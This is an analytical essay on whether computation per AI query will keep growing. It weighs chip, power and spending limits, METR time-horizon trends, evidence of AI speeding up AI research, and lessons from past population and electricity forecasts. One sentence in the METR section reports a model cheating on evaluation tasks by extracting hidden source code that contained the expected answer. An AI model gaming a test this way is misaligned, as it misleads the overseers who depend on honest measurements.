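Epoch AI also expects agentic capacity to grow more slowly from here. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier. A stock that grows 4.6-fold in a year, from 1 to 4.6, gains 3.6 from that year's sales. If the next year's sales add 3.3 times as much, or 11.9, the stock grows only 3.6-fold. If sales keep growing at that rate, the stock's growth settles towards 3.3-fold a year, which would allow capacity per query to grow about 12-fold over five years if queries double annually. The next hardware gain is also smaller. By Epoch AI's model, Nvidia's VR200 will have about 2.2 times the agentic capacity of a GB300, which has eight times that of an H200.

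The calculation assumes that answering queries takes a constant share of the world's AI chips, but that share could rise. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 computing power roughly evenly between inference and research, including training. Moving everything to inference would double OpenAI's capacity for queries, but only once, and OpenAI would have to stop developing models. The leading developers could also take chips from other users. Epoch AI's central estimates for five of these developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world total at more than 15 million. Taking over the rest would multiply the five developers' capacity by about 2.4.

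In the extreme case, both shifts together would raise the limit from 3.7-fold to about 18-fold. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that the global stock tripled, but not every company can grow faster than the global stock.

These limits rule out some forecasts. Schneider Electric's reported totals for 2025 and 2030 implied a 27- to 46-fold rise in computation per query if the average query initially used 0.34 Wh. With queries doubling every year, only the 64-fold limit would allow that. An exponential fitted to OpenRouter's token counts gives 12-fold growth over five years, while the two power laws give 2.4-fold and 4.1-fold. If computation per token stays constant, the power-law forecasts are close to what growth in peak computing power allows, but the exponential would require capacity to grow at least 3.3-fold a year.

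### Chips, power and money

Capacity may not keep growing even 2.5-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar has improved 1.49-fold a year since 2023, so 2.5-fold growth in computing power sold requires spending on chips to grow about 1.7-fold a year, or 13-fold over five years. Early in 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft would together make $600 billion of capital investments that year. If their capital spending grew at the same rate as spending on chips, after five years it would be about $8 trillion a year, or roughly a quarter of today's American GDP.

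If spending on chips levelled off instead, the computing power sold each quarter would grow only 1.49-fold a year. The stock of computing power would grow faster at first, then slow to the same rate. If queries still doubled every year, computation per query would eventually have to fall by about a quarter annually.

Electricity sets a similar limit. Epoch AI estimated that the 15 million H100-equivalents would draw over 10 GW, and the equipment and buildings around the chips roughly double that, to about 20 GW. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and computation per unit of energy improves by 40% a year, the faster of DNV's two figures, electricity use would grow 18-fold in five years, to about 360 GW. That is around three quarters of average US electricity demand.

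In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel doubts that power will be the binding limit in the United States. He expects the tightest constraint by 2030 to be ASML, the Dutch company that makes the lithography machines used to print advanced chips.

AI chip production also had a one-time head start. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* notes that before ChatGPT, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could quickly shift production to AI. Once most of the suitable capacity is used for AI chips, further growth depends on building more factories and improving the chips.

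A financial downturn could slow growth before any physical limit does. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues expect the number of AI chips to rise tenfold by the end of 2028, but note that overspending on railways, electrification and the early internet led to recessions or crashes. Those cases show that investment can fall sharply even when a technology proves useful, though they don't help predict when a fall will happen.

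### Ord's argument about exponential costs

Toby Ord gives a reason why users might stop paying for more computation per query. His essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), examines charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. The model's score on a mathematics test rises in a straight line as it uses more computation, but the horizontal axis is logarithmic. In the middle of the range, the relation is roughly:

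score = a + k × log10(computation)

Here k is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in computation. If k is 20, going from 20% to 80% takes a thousandfold increase. Steady progress on the test therefore requires exponentially more computation.

Ord compares this with brute force. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues ran models up to thousands of times on each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Their results also look nearly straight on a logarithmic axis between about 20% and 80%. Ord guesses that o1 does better than brute force, but OpenAI left the numbers off the computation axis, so its chart provides little evidence.

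Ord's other example is o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. The high-computation version of o3 scored 88%, while the best o1 result was 32%. That version used more than a thousand times as much computation as the cheapest o1 setting and cost about $3,000 per puzzle, compared with about $3 for an untrained person. Ord estimated that each year better algorithms reduce the computation needed about threefold and hardware gets 1.4 times cheaper, which together cut the cost about fourfold. At that rate, the thousandfold gap would take five years to close.

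Epoch AI replies that such costs fall quickly. It has measured declines of 9- to 900-fold a year in the cost of a fixed level of performance, depending on the level, which would close a thousandfold gap in one to three years. The ninefold drop in tokens between o4-mini and GPT-5.2 also suggests rapid declines, and Ord's factor of four looks too low. Epoch AI adds that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, and that developers have probably made this training more efficient since o1 and o3.

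Neither argument is enough to predict slower growth in query complexity. Ord's formula describes the cost of capability, and it implies that computation per query will grow exponentially if people keep paying for steady gains. Growth slows only if a further gain is worth less than it costs. A user who values each improvement at twice the previous one but has to pay ten times as much for it will soon stop, though someone whose problem is worth millions of dollars may continue for much longer. Epoch AI's reply is also inconclusive, because users may spend the savings on harder tasks.

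The two sides also disagree about longer tasks. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord found moderate evidence that the cost for an agent to do an hour's worth of human work, at the limit of its task time horizon, is rising exponentially. If costs rise faster than the length of the tasks, the longest tasks become less worthwhile to automate.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reached the opposite conclusion. It found that the cost of successive leading models, relative to human pay, did not rise for tasks at their 50% time horizons. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the time horizon doubled about every three months. If that is right, cost isn't yet the main limit on long tasks, and users could pay for much more computation before a person became cheaper. This weakens the argument that users' budgets will slow growth, although the analysis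 concerns the longest tasks that models can do, not the average query.

### Why an early S-curve doesn't show its ceiling

The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic:

y = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − tm)))

L is the ceiling, k is the initial growth rate, and tm is the date when y reaches half the ceiling. Long before tm, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the formula is approximately:

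y ≈ L·e^(−k·tm)·e^(kt)

This is an exponential, and the ceiling L and midpoint tm affect it only through the product L·e^(−k·tm). Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint later by (ln 2)/k years leaves that product unchanged. For a quantity that starts out doubling every year, a curve with twice the ceiling and a midpoint one year later fits the early data almost equally well.

The curves below all start at 1 and initially double about once a year. A forecaster has the values for years 0 to 3.

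| Ceiling | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 8 | Year 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.94 | 3.64 | 6.49 | 27 | 30 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 3.88 | 7.48 | 72 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 3.99 | 7.94 | 204 | 891 |
| None (exponential) | 2.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 256 | 8,192 |

In year 3, the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 is less than 7% below the exponential. Ten years later, the exponential is more than 80 times as high. A logistic curve's proportional growth rate is k(1 − y/L), where k is the initial rate, y is the current value and L is the ceiling, so at a tenth of the ceiling the rate has fallen by only a tenth. No public data on queries are precise enough to detect so small a drop. Adjusting k would bring the early values of the two curves even closer together.

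A visible bend isn't conclusive either, because growth can pause and then resume. An S-curve fitted to the largest training runs in 2020 would probably have levelled off near AlphaGo Zero or GPT-3, but Grok 4 later used more than a thousand times GPT-3's compute. A new S-curve can also begin before the old one has levelled off. In *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord expects only "a bit of slowdown" in the near term. He thinks developers can scale up reinforcement learning about tenfold before it uses as much compute as the earlier stage of training, and about tenfold again after that.

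Chip sales are a real example of the problem. Epoch AI reports that the computing power sold per quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A power law that matches both rates starts in mid-2021 and has an exponent of about 3.4. Under this power law, quarterly sales would grow ninefold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2031, compared with 98-fold if they kept growing 2.5-fold a year.

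The power law also implies that growth has slowed since 2024, from about fourfold to about twofold a year. Epoch AI finds some evidence of further slowing, but it isn't statistically significant and may be only a lull between chip generations. Nvidia hadn't yet recorded sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026, and the computing power of the Google chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters.

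The ceiling, L, therefore has to come from outside the fitted data. If it comes from an estimate of capacity, only k and tm remain to fit, and a few points can give a usable forecast. But the forecast is only as reliable as the assumed ceiling, which rises each year as companies install more chips.

### The reply that limits move

The record of earlier predictions gives some reason to doubt that growth will slow. Carey and CSET were right that the 3.4-month doubling would end, but training compute kept growing about fivefold a year, and spending has kept pace. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, in line with an earlier projection. Software has also made existing chips more productive. According to DataCentreNews UK, Nvidia says that customers using Blackwell have cut the cost per token by up to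 tenfold, though Nvidia sells Blackwell and the figure describes the best cases.

The reply is weaker against the capacity calculation than against a fixed ceiling. Growth of 2.6- or 4.6-fold a year already includes new chips and higher spending. Computation per query can therefore exceed the calculated limits only if chips improve or spending rises faster than in the past year, or if queries take a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's data on the next chip generation suggest that agentic capacity, at least, will grow more slowly. Anthropic has also reduced users' quotas at peak hours, a sign that supply is already tight.

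Software can raise the limit on tokens per query without changing the limit on FLOP per query. Epoch AI notes that the number of tokens processed by Google, and by all providers, has grown about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as the capacity to run a model of fixed size. Providers may have had spare chips, but smaller and more efficient models probably account for much of the difference. If the computation per token halved every year, the 3.7-fold limit on growth in FLOP per query would allow tokens per query to grow almost 120-fold in five years.

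## The view that growth will speed up

Some forecasters expect AI's growth rate to keep rising. AI agents already do part of the research at the companies that build them. If they help create better agents, which then help even more, each round of improvement takes less time than the last. Users could give these agents longer and longer jobs, and computation per query would grow faster than any exponential.

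In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020), Kendiukhov gives a simple model of this feedback. While humans design AI, its capability A grows at a constant rate r. Once A exceeds human intelligence, AI takes over the design work, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A:

dA/dt = k·A²

Here k is a constant. The solution is a hyperbola that becomes infinite 1/r years after the handover. Kendiukhov used processor speed as a rough measure of capability and assumed that it doubles every 18 months. That gives an r of about 0.46 per year, so the curve becomes infinite after about 2.2 years.

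The result depends heavily on the power of A. If the equation is dA/dt = k·A^n with n above 1, A becomes infinite after 1/((n − 1)r) years, which is 2.2 years for n = 2 but 22 years for n = 1.1. With n = 1, growth stays exponential. If the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of A, growth keeps accelerating but A never becomes infinite. Kendiukhov points out that data from the exponential period can't show which version is right, because each fits with a suitable k. The best evidence for the feedback would be a growth rate that has already begun to rise.

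### METR's task time horizon

Much of the evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its task time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues used 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people between one second and 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and ran each AI agent about eight times on every one. They then fitted this curve to each agent's successes and failures:

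probability of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which the probability of success is one half. This horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Regressing the log of h on release dates gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

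In January 2026, METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models (METR, 2026). The doubling time now depended strongly on the starting year of the fit.

| Estimate | Doubling time (days) | Growth per year | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper, models since 2019 | 207 | 3.4-fold | 39-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2019 | 196 | 3.6-fold | 48-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 | 6.9-fold | 330-fold |
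| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 | 17-fold | 5,300-fold |

The last three rows come from one table, but their projections differ by a factor of about 110. The choice of tasks also affects the projection. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, which gives 99-fold growth over three years instead of 330-fold.

The newest models are also the hardest to measure. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and relied on estimates for the rest. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks. A month later, METR found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

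The essay *How to game the METR plot* raises a different objection, that given METR's success curve, a new model that solves just one more task is almost guaranteed to continue the trend. The objection has some merit because task lengths run from seconds to days. Solving slightly harder tasks therefore multiplies the horizon instead of adding a fixed amount, so steady progress can look exponential. But the slope still depends on how quickly developers produce models that solve more tasks.

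METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but when models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff judged none of them useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models can finish tasks lasting about a work week and that their time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That second-hand figure implies about 1,000-fold growth over three years, but it is slower than the 89-day doubling, so it gives no sign that growth sped up again in 2026.

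### From task length to computation

The time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an AI system runs or how many tokens it uses. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer steps. To get from task length to computation, a forecaster needs a second quantity:

computation per query = human hours of work per query × computation per human hour

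The horizon is an indirect indicator of the first term because it shows roughly how long a job users could delegate, not the length of the jobs they do delegate, and most people still ask short questions. The second term, computation per human hour, can fall as models become more efficient. If it stayed constant and the average job grew as fast as the horizon, the 207-day doubling would raise query complexity 39-fold in three years. The 89-day doubling would raise it 5,300-fold, but growth in chip capacity allows at most about a 12-fold increase if the number of queries doubles every year.

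OpenAI's own use of agents illustrates the difficulty. Its median researcher used about $2,400 of agent time a day in October 2026, up 62% from September, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If that monthly growth continued for a year, daily use would rise roughly 300-fold, to over $700,000 per researcher. The figure also covers all of a researcher's queries, and more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, so much of the increase may come from more queries rather than larger ones.

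### Benchmarks and real work

OpenAI also reported that the share of research tasks its agents complete on their own rose between March and the autumn, from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's and Google's data to argue that METR's trend greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can do. He adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart.

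Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups of tasks, METR's formula roughly puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in the autumn. This implies a doubling time of five to six months, which is between METR's shortest and longest estimates. The calculation uses only two success rates for each date, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If the tasks became harder, the true improvement was larger.

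The horizons of 2.2 hours and a work week may differ partly because they are measured in different people's hours. METR's times come from people who are new to the project. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers on some of METR's own software problems. If OpenAI's hours are those of its experienced staff, 2.2 hours would correspond to 11 to 40 contractor hours, and the top of that range is a work week. This could explain much of the gap between the two horizons, but not the slower growth that Naam reports.

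### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The most direct evidence for the feedback comes from METR's November 2026 investigation of Anthropic, summarised in the thezvi blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research, and found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

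Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted some key findings, including the analysis of bottlenecks. The acceleration is also clearest in models that Anthropic hasn't released. According to the post, someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at the same pace.

OpenAI's figures show a smaller change. On its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI measures 14 points a year for the best models since September 2024, so OpenAI's rate is only about 17% higher. The two companies may well differ, and so may their measurements, but if the pace had doubled generally, OpenAI's figures should show it too.

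Even if AI assistance doubles the growth rate once, growth is still exponential afterwards, only faster. Hyperbolic growth requires the rate to rise again with each further improvement, and comparing just two periods can't show that.

### A break or a continuing acceleration

Epoch AI tested the shape of capability growth in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to four measures: its own index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics score, and WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. It fitted each curve to the early data, scored its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test.

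Progress sped up on every measure except WeirdML V2. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for models without reasoning, did best across the other three measures. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On Epoch AI's index, the best models gained 14 points a year after reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

These results support a change of pace in 2024 better than a continuing acceleration, but they don't rule out the acceleration, since several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures. The improvement was also concentrated in mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. Reasoning models improved partly by using more computation per answer, so some of the acceleration resulted from rising query complexity and isn't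 independent evidence that query complexity will keep rising.

METR also compared curves and found that, for models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted the time horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejects S-curves because growth in the horizon hasn't visibly slowed and early data can't determine an S-curve's ceiling, but neither reason rules out a later slowdown.

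### When the curve's form decides the date

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has used time-horizon curves that rise faster than an exponential. In a simple version, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times (4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on) add up to 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever its value today.

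The table shows how long such a curve takes to reach a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of work.

| Horizon today | Every doubling takes four months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 28 months | 21 months |
| 1 hour | 44 months | 27 months |
| 1 second | 91 months | 36 months |

On the accelerating curve, a model that could manage only one-second tasks would be 15 months behind one that could manage 16-hour tasks. The measured horizon therefore hardly affects the end date, which the assumed 10% determines. The blogger titotal criticised the project's model for this reason in 2025, arguing that the form of the curve determines the result.

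A respectable argument supports this form. A system that could do any job a person can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so anyone who expects such a system by some date must expect the doubling time to shorten at some point. But the forecast depends on when the shortening starts and how fast it goes, and neither follows from this argument.

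One early comparison went against the accelerating curve. In *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter noted that the curve in *AI 2027* put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes that August. The longest 50% horizon in METR's January 2026 table is 320 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Since 80% horizons have typically been four to six times shorter, this implies an 80% horizon of about an hour, a quarter of the projected value. But according to thezvi's post, the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic came several months earlier than the scenario projected. *AI 2027* may have overestimated task length and underestimated how soon AI would speed up research.

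### The population forecast for November 2026

The classic hyperbolic forecast concerns world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, collected 24 population estimates from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists usually assume that growth slows as a population fills its environment. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that humans are different because they communicate and cooperate. More people develop better technology, which supports faster growth. They fitted this curve:

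N = K/(t0 − t)^k

N is the population and t is the year. A least-squares fit gave K = 1.79 × 10^11, k = 0.990 ± 0.009 and t0 = 2026.87 ± 5.5 years. The curve differed from the population estimates by about 7% on average. It diverges in mid-November 2026, and the researchers named Friday the 13th as the date. Yakovenko (2025) writes in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that they chose the exact day as a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday.

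Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, derive the same shape from interactions between pairs of people. A population of N contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so if growth is proportional to the number of pairs, it rises with the square of N. They also show that the infinity comes from treating time as continuous. If time in the same model advances in separate steps, the population grows explosively but stays finite at every date.

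The 1960 team also tried a kind of backtest, calculating that Charlemagne could have used the equation to predict the divergence date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Their own forecast went only 4% beyond the last data point, which made it seem safer still, but that 4% contained infinitely many doublings. On this curve the population doubles each time the time left before the divergence date halves, so it should have doubled by about 1992, again by 2010 and again by 2018.

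Population kept pace with the forecast for more than thirty years. In 1987 Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the divergence date. After that, the forecast quickly rose above the actual population. It gives 7.0 billion people for mid-2000, when there were about 6.1 billion, and 54 billion for mid-2023, when there were 8.06 billion.

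The growth rate had peaked much earlier, at about 2% a year in the late 1960s, and then fell as people in one country after another chose to have fewer children. On the 1960 curve, it should have risen from 1.7% in 1970 to 2.7% in 1990. Kendiukhov dates the end of the hyperbolic trend to about 1970 because that date refers to the growth rate. Yakovenko sees the departure only after 2000 because that date refers to population size, which took decades to fall behind the curve.

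### What the 2025 reanalysis found

Yakovenko refitted population growth using data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted 1/N against time, where N is population, because a hyperbola with k = 1 then becomes a straight line that reaches zero at the divergence date. The data follow a straight line from about 1800 to 2000, which would reach zero in 2030 if extended. The hyperbolic period as a whole began around 1700, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and the use of fossil fuels.

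Before 1700, growth followed a slower curve that would have diverged in 3130. A forecaster in Elizabeth I's time who fitted that curve would have been about 1,100 years off, not 110. Ancient population figures are reconstructions, and the apparent success of the 1960 backtest depends partly on the choice of figures and curve.

After 2000, the values of 1/N bend away from the line and stay above zero. Yakovenko fits the bend with a curve that peaks in 2030 at 8.23 billion people and then declines, whereas the United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s. His curve matches three centuries of data, but it is another extrapolation from a well-fitting formula, and its forecast already looks doubtful. Population was growing by roughly 70 million a year in 2023, and at that rate it would pass 8.23 billion by about the start of 2026.

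### What carries over to AI

The population case shows that a good fit and a plausible mechanism don't make an extrapolation reliable. Von Foerster and his colleagues had nearly two thousand years of estimates, a small error in the exponent and a sensible explanation for the acceleration. That explanation no longer held once larger populations and better technology stopped leading to more births. AI forecasters have much shorter records. METR's covers about seven years, and the OpenRouter averages for tokens per request cover two.

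The AI feedback may not fail in the same way. In *1960* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander suggests that AI could restart the loop that broke in the twentieth century, because it offers a way to turn money into researchers without waiting for people to have children. A company can buy chips and run thousands more agents within months, whereas a baby born today takes over twenty years to become a scientist. Whether more agents produce faster progress depends on how quickly research becomes harder and how much of it needs chips or experiments that agents can't speed up, neither of which can be learned from population data.

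Yakovenko also suggests that hyperbolic population growth had to end because the time population takes to grow by a given factor can't keep shrinking once it is comparable to a human lifetime. The equivalent limit for AI may be the time needed to train and test a new model, although one release can also bring a larger jump than the last.

World population stayed above the 1960 curve for more than two decades after its growth rate had peaked, so the most useful lesson for query complexity is to watch the growth rate as well as the level. Checking whether computation per query is accelerating would require several comparable yearly growth rates, but three yearly averages from OpenRouter provide only two.

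## The view that forecasts should be built from causes, and the record of electricity forecasts

World population fell below the 1960 curve because people chose to have fewer children, and the formula did not account for that choice. Jonathan Koomey and Eric Masanet, who have long studied the electricity use of computers, have a similar objection to fitted curves in general. They argue that a curve shows only the combined effect of several causes, and that forecasters should estimate each cause separately. For data centres, the main causes are the number and type of machines, the energy each one uses, the work it does, and how fast companies can build more.

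### Two trends that nearly cancelled out

Koomey, Schmidt and Das (2025), in *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*, start from the amount of computation and the energy each unit of it takes. When the industry is growing fast they add a third factor, the number of chips, servers and backup generators that factories can supply. (Nvidia paid for the report.)

Data centres' electricity use roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005, both in the United States and worldwide. A forecast that extended that growth to 2018 would have put use at six times the 2005 level. But the industry turned its attention to efficiency, and growth had slowed by 2010. Use then grew little between 2010 and 2018.

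For the last of those periods, *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, 2020) estimated that the world's data centres used about 205 TWh in 2018, only 6% more than in 2010, although computing output had risen by 550%. Output grew 26% a year, while the energy used per unit of output fell 20% a year. If the energy per unit had fallen 13% a year instead, electricity use would have more than doubled. A flat line fits the electricity record for those years well, but it doesn't show that the result depended on efficiency gains nearly offsetting the growth in output.

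Separate estimates also help to identify savings that can't be repeated. Spencer and Singh discuss one of these, lowering power usage effectiveness, in the IEA's 2026 report *Key Questions on Energy and AI*. Power usage effectiveness is a building's total electricity use divided by the amount its computing equipment uses. Older sites have a ratio of 1.5 to 1.7, and the best large ones 1.1 to 1.2. Moving from 1.6 to 1.2 cuts the total by a quarter, but the ratio can't fall below 1, so a site at 1.2 can save at most another 17% this way.

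### Forecasts that were too high

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) describes an expensive forecasting failure in the Pacific Northwest. Electricity demand there had grown 7% a year for 20 years, nearly quadrupling. Forecasters extended the trend, and a public power company in Washington State began building five nuclear plants. The energy shocks of the mid-1970s ended the growth. The company completed one plant and in 1983 announced that it couldn't repay $2.25 billion of bonds.

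In 1999 the consultant Mark Mills estimated that the internet was already using about 8% of US electricity. He and Peter Huber wrote in *Forbes* that the digital economy could use half of the grid's electricity within a decade. Koomey and his colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the 8% estimate one type of equipment at a time and found it about eight times too high. According to Koomey and colleagues, data centres, not counting home and office computers, still used only about 2% of US electricity in 2020. Mills's main error was in the starting level, which researchers can correct by counting equipment but not by fitting a growth curve.

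Andrae and Edler's *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology* (2015) gave three scenarios for data centre electricity use in 2030: 1,137 TWh in the best case, 2,967 TWh in the expected case and 7,933 TWh in the worst. With networks and devices included, communication technology would use between 8% and 51% of the world's electricity. The IEA now projects 950 TWh for data centres in 2030, below even the best case. But Andrae and Edler did separate the causes, multiplying projected data traffic by an assumed energy per unit of traffic, so their forecast illustrates the risk of relying on assumed inputs as much as the risk of extrapolating curves.

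Utilities have made similar but milder errors. Koomey and colleagues collected forecasts from 14 utilities and grid operators that produce about three quarters of US electricity. Between 2009 and 2023, their forecasts were typically too high. The forecasts made in 2023 then rose sharply, to 26% growth by 2033.

Part of the rise comes from counting requests to connect new data centres. Developers often apply to several utilities for a project they intend to build only once. After the utility AEP Ohio tightened its requirements in 2025, the requests it was considering fell from 30 GW to 13 GW, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports. In Texas, large users had asked for over 230 GW by January 2026, while the state's record demand is 85 GW. Adding up planned projects can mislead as badly as extending a curve, even though the resulting forecast appears to be based on causes.

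London Economics International (2025) checked the US projections against the supply of chips. According to CIO Dive, it found that data centres on the projected scale would need 90% of the world's chips through 2030, and called this unrealistic. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, commissioned the analysis. The check is useful but doesn't show a huge overestimate. If the United States ends up with about 70% of the world's AI capacity, roughly its present share, the projections are too high by about 30%. The check also depends on a forecast of chip production, which has been growing fast.

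### The record since the AI boom

The years of flat demand were a poor guide to what followed. Data centres' electricity use grew 17% in 2025, according to IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, while the world's total grew 3%. Electricity use in data centres built mainly for AI grew 50%. US electricity use has risen more than 4% since ChatGPT's launch, more than in the previous 15 years combined.

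Koomey and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that national data showed no explosive growth. That was correct for their data, which ended in 2023, a year when US electricity use fell. Even now, national use has grown slowly, by 4% in three and a half years. But a reader who took the report as a forecast for data centres would have been surprised by what happened in 2025.

The 17% growth in data centres' electricity use in 2025 was in line with the IEA's projections from April of that year. Its central projection has hardly changed since, with use rising from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. It projects that AI-focused centres will use 465 TWh in 2030, a little over three times their 2025 level, which implies that they used about 150 TWh in 2025. The table uses these figures to show what happens if AI-focused centres and other centres each keep growing as they did in 2025.

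| Data centres | 2025 (TWh) | Growth in 2025 | 2030 if that growth continues (TWh) | 2030 in the IEA's central projection (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused | about 150 | 50% | about 1,140 | 465 |
| Other | about 335 | about 6% | about 450 | 485 |
| Sum of the two | 485 | 17% | about 1,590 | 950 |

Extending the total as a single series, at 17% a year, gives only about 1,060 TWh. Forecasting each part separately and adding the results gives a total about 50% higher, because the fast-growing part makes up more of the total each year. In this case, a curve fitted to the total would miss an acceleration that is already under way.

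The IEA's projection for AI-focused centres is much lower than the trend because its model starts from physical equipment. Spencer and Singh estimate how many servers manufacturers will ship, especially those with specialised AI chips, and calculate how much electricity those servers will use. Memory is the tightest constraint for now. AI chips need large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, and analysts estimate that factories can make enough for at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. A new chip factory takes about two years to start production.

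These limits are good evidence for the next year or two. After that, the model depends on industry projections, in which yearly shipments of AI chips rise only 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030. The 465 TWh figure corresponds to growth of about 25% a year in AI-focused centres' electricity use. If computation per unit of energy improves 30% to 40% a year, the range Spencer and Singh give for leading chips, the centres' computation grows 1.6- to 1.8-fold a year. Epoch AI has measured 2.5-fold annual growth in the computing power of chips sold. The IEA's central case was not produced by fitting a curve, but it therefore still includes a forecast that growth in computation will slow considerably.

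The IEA also publishes three other cases, for faster adoption, slower adoption and greater efficiency. In its 2025 report, the IEA projected that data centres' electricity use would more than double by 2030 in the central case and triple in the highest. The 2026 update brings the highest case closer to the central one in the near term because of the shortages, but allows for more growth after 2030.

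### RAND's extrapolation and Schneider Electric's scenarios

In early 2025, RAND's *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* took the opposite approach and extended exponential growth. It projects that AI data centres worldwide could need 68 GW by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. The 2030 figure assumes that the supply of AI chips keeps growing exponentially. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives the earlier figures in the series as 0.4 GW in 2020, 4.3 GW in 2023 and 21 GW in 2025. The series implies growth of 2.2-fold a year up to 2025 and 1.7-fold a year afterwards, so even this forecast includes some slowing.

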